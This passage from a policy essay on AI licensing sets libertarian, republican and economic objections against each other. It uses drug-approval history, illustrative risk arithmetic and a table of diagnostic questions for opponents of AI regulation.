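This defence is not foolish, but it predicts how institutions will behave, so it needs relevant evidence. China's regulators do not answer to independent courts or a freely elected legislature, so their registry shows how far a power can grow when little restrains it, which republicans already expected. The defence needs cases in which an agency evaded published criteria and a working appeals process, and some idea of how often this happens.

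High costs are also not enough to show capture. An honest agency with an expensive test will drive out small companies, which is bad for competition but gives no official arbitrary power over anyone. Better evidence would be that newcomers wait longer or fail more often than established companies with comparable models, or that the established companies write the tests.

The history of drug approval illustrates the difference between the two objections. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recounts that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and approved it for high blood pressure only in 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Similar delays to medical discoveries would be a powerful objection to AI licensing. But officials can cause such delays while following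 every rule, so the example does not show that licensing leads to arbitrary power.

The defence also has to compare a ban with the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-designed licensing law has a 30% chance of giving officials arbitrary power within ten years. Under the ban, there is a 20% chance that officials will get such power by some other route, such as export controls, and an independent 25% chance that a private gatekeeper will. The chance that at least one of these happens is 40%, so the ban protects people less, even though officials are more likely to gain such power under the licensing law. If the gatekeeper risk is only 10%, the total falls to 28% and the ban is slightly better. Nobody knows the real numbers, and advocates on both sides usually estimate only the risk they already worry about.

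An effective ban on compute controls would also have to cover export law and federal emergency powers, which state right-to-compute laws can't limit. Those state laws allow restrictions that serve a compelling interest, so they aren't outright bans.

Anyone who relies on this defence can argue only that a fair licence probably won't stay fair, not that it wrongs the developer who has to apply for it. They would have to reconsider if an agency kept to its rules for twenty years, but someone who believes in a right to compute would not.

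### Three questions that tell the objections apart

Asking an opponent of an AI law three questions will usually reveal which objection they hold.

| Question | Libertarian | Republican | Economic objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fixed rules and an appeal satisfy you? | No, unless the activity gravely endangers others | Largely, if the people affected share control of the rules | Only if they made approval quick and cheap |
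| Would you object if permission were always granted? | Yes | Yes, if officials could refuse at will | Only to the cost and delay |
| Do you object when a company holds the same power? | No, if it keeps its contracts | Yes, if customers can't easily leave | Only if it raises prices or slows innovation |

Ball came close to answering the question about fixed rules. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each frontier model was likely to take over the world. He said he would not support it, for many reasons, but would not be particularly worried about the outcome. He was much more worried about a panel of unions and other interested parties with a vague mandate to consider jobs and danger. So a large part of his objection concerns how much discretion a regulator has, and a supporter of licensing could win some of his agreement by narrowing the test.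 Someone who defends a ban on interference as a safeguard may answer no for a different reason, because she doubts the rules would stay fixed, so it helps to ask her to suppose that they did.

Libertarians and republicans may both answer yes to the question about permission, so a follow-up should ask why the agency approves everyone. If it does so because its director is generous, both object. If a statute obliges it to, the republican has little left to object to, but the libertarian still sees no reason why a peaceful developer should have to apply.

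Many people who appeal to liberty hesitate over the question about companies. Keith Ammon, the New Hampshire legislator who sponsored both the amendment and HB 1124, told Pluribus News that "three giant companies controlling the whole space" would be a dystopian future. He blamed regulation for favouring large companies, and a libertarian could share his fear as long as the state was the cause. Whether he is also a republican depends on whether he would still object if the three companies had won their position in a free market. McGarry values companies such as Anthropic as a counterweight to the government. A republican can agree, but would also want to know what protects a customer from Anthropic.
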